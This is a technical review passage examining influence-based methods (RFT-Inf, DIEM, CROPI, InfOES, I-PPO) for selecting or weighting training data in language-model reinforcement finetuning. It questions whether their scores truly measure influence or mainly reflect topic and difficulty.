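$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\left(\bar g_{\text{right}}-\bar g_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where $\bar g_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. *Behavior Injection* (2025) derives the same factor for a prompt's influence over one training step. The factor is 0.5 if the model gets the prompt right half of the time, 0.1 if it does so 1% of the time, and zero if it always succeeds or always fails. Ranking prompts by raw influence is therefore partly a way of choosing prompts of medium difficulty.

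### Agreement with the rest of the data

*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents RFT-Inf, a method for estimating how removing a training example would change the final training reward. RFT-Inf works back through the training run and simplifies the result to a comparison of gradients. An example scores high if its gradient points in the same direction as the average gradient of all the training examples. Tan and colleagues report that RFT-Inf raised rewards and made training converge faster.

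The final reward depends on everything that happens after the model trains on the example, including the answers the changed model would write. A comparison of gradients does not account for those answers. Like IIF's scores, it can also undervalue a useful example because it is unusual.

A later method by some of the same researchers, DIEM, has a more modest aim. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning*, ask how much less a single training step would improve the model's results on the current batch if the step left out one example. To first order, the answer is

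$$\text{score}(z)=\eta\,g_z^\top\sum_{z'\in\text{batch}}g_{z'}$$

DIEM keeps all the examples but gives them different weights. With DIEM, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that reads both images and text, averaged 67.3% over six benchmarks, compared with 64.9% with ordinary GRPO. Training took 71.2 hours instead of 70.3.

The published formulas can't explain this gain. DIEM chooses the weights that maximize the weighted sum of the scores without changing the length of the batch's total gradient. That weighted sum is the learning rate times the dot product of the original total gradient and the reweighted one. With the length fixed, the dot product is largest when the two gradients are identical, so the best reweighted step is the ordinary step. For example, if two examples have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, their scores are $\eta$ and $4\eta$, but the solution gives both a weight of 1.

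Yet Tan and colleagues report that the weights moved from easy prompts towards hard ones during training. Their program must therefore differ from the formulas, and it is unclear what its weights measured.

### Reusing old answers

Scoring every prompt in a dataset with the current model would normally mean sampling new answers to all of them. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, found that sampling answers to a batch of 128 prompts took 320 seconds with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, while computing and applying gradients took 36. Their method, CROPI, avoids the sampling by reusing answers that the initial model wrote before training:

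1. Sample several answers to every prompt from the initial model $\pi_0$, check them, and compute their GRPO advantages.
2. At a later checkpoint $\pi_\theta$, estimate each prompt's gradient from these old answers. Each token's contribution gets a weight of $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_0$, the token's current probability divided by its original one.
3. Do the same for a small set of validation prompts, and score each training prompt by the cosine between its gradient and the average validation gradient.
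4. Train with GRPO on the top tenth of the prompts for 100 or 200 steps, then score all the prompts again.

The estimated gradient for a prompt $s$ with $K$ old answers is

$$\hat g(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\hat A_k}{|y_k|}\sum_{t}\rho_{k,t}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid s,y_{k,<t})$$

where $|y_k|$ is the number of tokens in answer $k$. The cosine removes the difficulty factor, although a prompt still gets no gradient if the initial model always solved it or always failed. That left only about 19,000 of the 47,000 prompts to score for the smallest model. A problem that the initial model never solved stays out of the selection for the whole run, even if the model later solves it half of the time.

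CROPI thus estimates the effect of one more step on a prompt by treating the initial model's answers as if the current model had written them. Zhu and colleagues tested this substitution on 50 prompts at step 200. For 40 of them, the cosine between the gradients from old and new answers was above 0.6. But selection depends more on how the prompts are ranked. When Zhu and colleagues ranked the prompts by similarity to each prompt in turn, the two sets of gradients had only 28.8% of the top tenth in common. Compressing the gradients adds further error.

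Even so, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 2.66 times fewer steps with CROPI than with the full dataset to reach the same accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, two collections of maths problems. Each round of scoring took 1.2 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, and the training that followed took 5.2 hours, so the overall speedup was closer to 2.2 times. Within 2,000 steps, the best accuracy was only slightly higher with CROPI (71.05%) than with all the data (70.17%).

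Zhu and colleagues took up to 100 validation prompts from each test benchmark and excluded them from the reported results. When the validation prompts came from GSM8K, 71% of the 100 top-ranked training prompts were from GSM8K's training set at the start of training, and 99% were by step 800. The scores may therefore have largely identified problems of the same kind as the validation questions.

### Filtering fresh answers

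*Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InfOES, which scores the answers in each new batch and drops the lowest-scoring 15%. InfOES uses the same target and product of gradients as IIF, but computes the target from the current model's answers to separate validation prompts. Eight validation prompts were enough to represent a goal such as harmlessness. Each score estimates what one answer contributes to a single update, with all other answers held fixed.

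Some of the scores make intuitive sense. When one prompt asked which car parts to steal, the model suggested some, and the reward model penalised the answer heavily. This experience scored +0.50, since training on it makes such answers less likely. Another prompt asked how to humiliate someone, and the model answered with advice about kindness. The reward model penalised this harmless answer too, and the experience scored −0.53. A maths problem also scored negatively when the goal was harmlessness.

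Gong and colleagues tested InfOES on TinyLlama-1.1B and Alpaca-7B, with PPO, GRPO and a third algorithm. InfOES needed about 20% fewer steps to match the best result of ordinary training. In a timed comparison with PPO on TinyLlama, the total time fell from 414 minutes to 367, even though scoring took 29 minutes.

They also trained models on only a quarter of each batch, which tests the ranking more directly. The table gives the reward on test prompts for harmlessness and helpfulness.

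| Training data | TinyLlama-1.1B | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | −3.08 | −2.21 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | −4.49 | −2.53 |
| Random quarter | −2.04 | −1.29 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | −1.76 | −0.82 |

Training on the lowest-scoring quarter made both models worse than no training, so the scores were useful for finding groups of harmful experiences. They were less useful for finding especially helpful ones, since the highest-scoring quarter beat a random quarter by much less.

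I-PPO, the method of Shu and colleagues, uses human-preferred worked solutions for validation instead of the model's own answers. Like InfOES, it estimates the effect of one small step. It discards episodes with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. Shu and colleagues tested it on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five datasets of maths, physics and everyday reasoning. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3-8B answered 68.3% of questions correctly with I-PPO, compared with 55.7% with PPO.

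Scoring takes about 0.12 seconds per episode, or about a minute for a buffer of 512. Each round is slower than in ordinary PPO at first, but later more of the scores are negative, so fewer episodes remain to train on and the whole run takes less time. I-PPO gave better results than discarding half of the episodes at random, but Shu and colleagues didn't compare it with a difficulty filter.

I-PPO may also have an advantage over the random filter because the worked solutions influence every I-PPO update. A fairer comparison would give ordinary PPO some extra supervised training on the same solutions.

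Shu and colleagues also examined whether the scores detect bad reasoning behind correct answers. They had GPT-4o label the episodes, and its labels matched human ones in 93 of 100 checked cases. Among the smallest model's episodes with correct maths answers, 30% of those with negative scores skipped essential steps, compared with 19% of those with positive scores. Another 9% of the negative-scoring episodes and 4% of the positive-scoring ones reached the right answer through wrong steps. The scores therefore carry some information about reasoning, but GPT-4o found no flaw in more than half of the correct answers that I-PPO discarded.

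### Do better models show that the scores are right?

The next table compares three of the methods against training on all the data, random selection or weighting, and the best difficulty-based alternative tested. The InfOES row gives average rewards for harmlessness, and the other rows give percentages of correct answers. MathVerse is a set of maths problems with diagrams.

| Method and task | All data | Random | Difficulty | Influence |
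|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfOES, TinyLlama-1.1B, three datasets | 3.45 | 3.02 | 3.39 | 3.72 |
| CROPI, Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K and MATH | 69.4 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 70.3 |
| DIEM, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, MathVerse | 52.7 | 53.0 | 54.9 | 58.0 |

Influence scores give the best result in every row of the table, so they are useful for training. It is much less clear that this is because they correctly estimate the effect of removing an example. DIEM has the largest percentage-point gain over training on all the data, yet its formulas imply no change to training.

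CROPI may have outperformed the difficulty filters because it chose new prompts every 200 steps, while the filters chose theirs only once, before training. When Zhu and colleagues used influence scores to choose only once, accuracy after 1,000 steps was 68.7%, lower than with either difficulty filter or with all the data. A difficulty filter that also chose again every 200 steps might have done as well as CROPI, but they didn't test one. Choosing at random every 200 steps gave the 68.0% in the table, so the scores do contain something useful, which could be influence, the topic of the prompt, or how hard the current model finds it. The prompts CROPI ranked highest for MATH were ones that the current model solved 75% to 87% of the time.

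To separate these explanations, one could group the prompts by source and current success rate, shuffle the scores within each group, and train on the new top tenth. If accuracy stayed the same, the scores of individual prompts would have added nothing beyond topic and difficulty. For InfOES, one could shuffle the scores among answers with similar prompts and rewards.

A filter can also work well when its scores are very inaccurate. If some answers in a batch have wrong rewards, removing half of those answers helps, even if the scores rank the rest at random. A higher benchmark average therefore doesn't show that the scores of individual prompts or answers are right, which they must be to explain why a model solved a particular problem.

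The direct test of these scores is to retrain without some of the data and compare the resulting change with the scores. Gong and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Shu and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The closest evidence is from the retraining tests in *RL-IF* on simulated robots and FrozenLake, which did not involve language models or these scores.

The test is feasible for prompts. At the speed Zhu and colleagues report, training their smallest model for 200 steps on each of 100 random subsets of prompts would take about 22 days on one machine with eight graphics processors, though noise between runs might require several repeats. Testing single answers would be much harder, because each step uses 1,024 answers and leaving out one of them would probably change the final model far less than a new random seed would.
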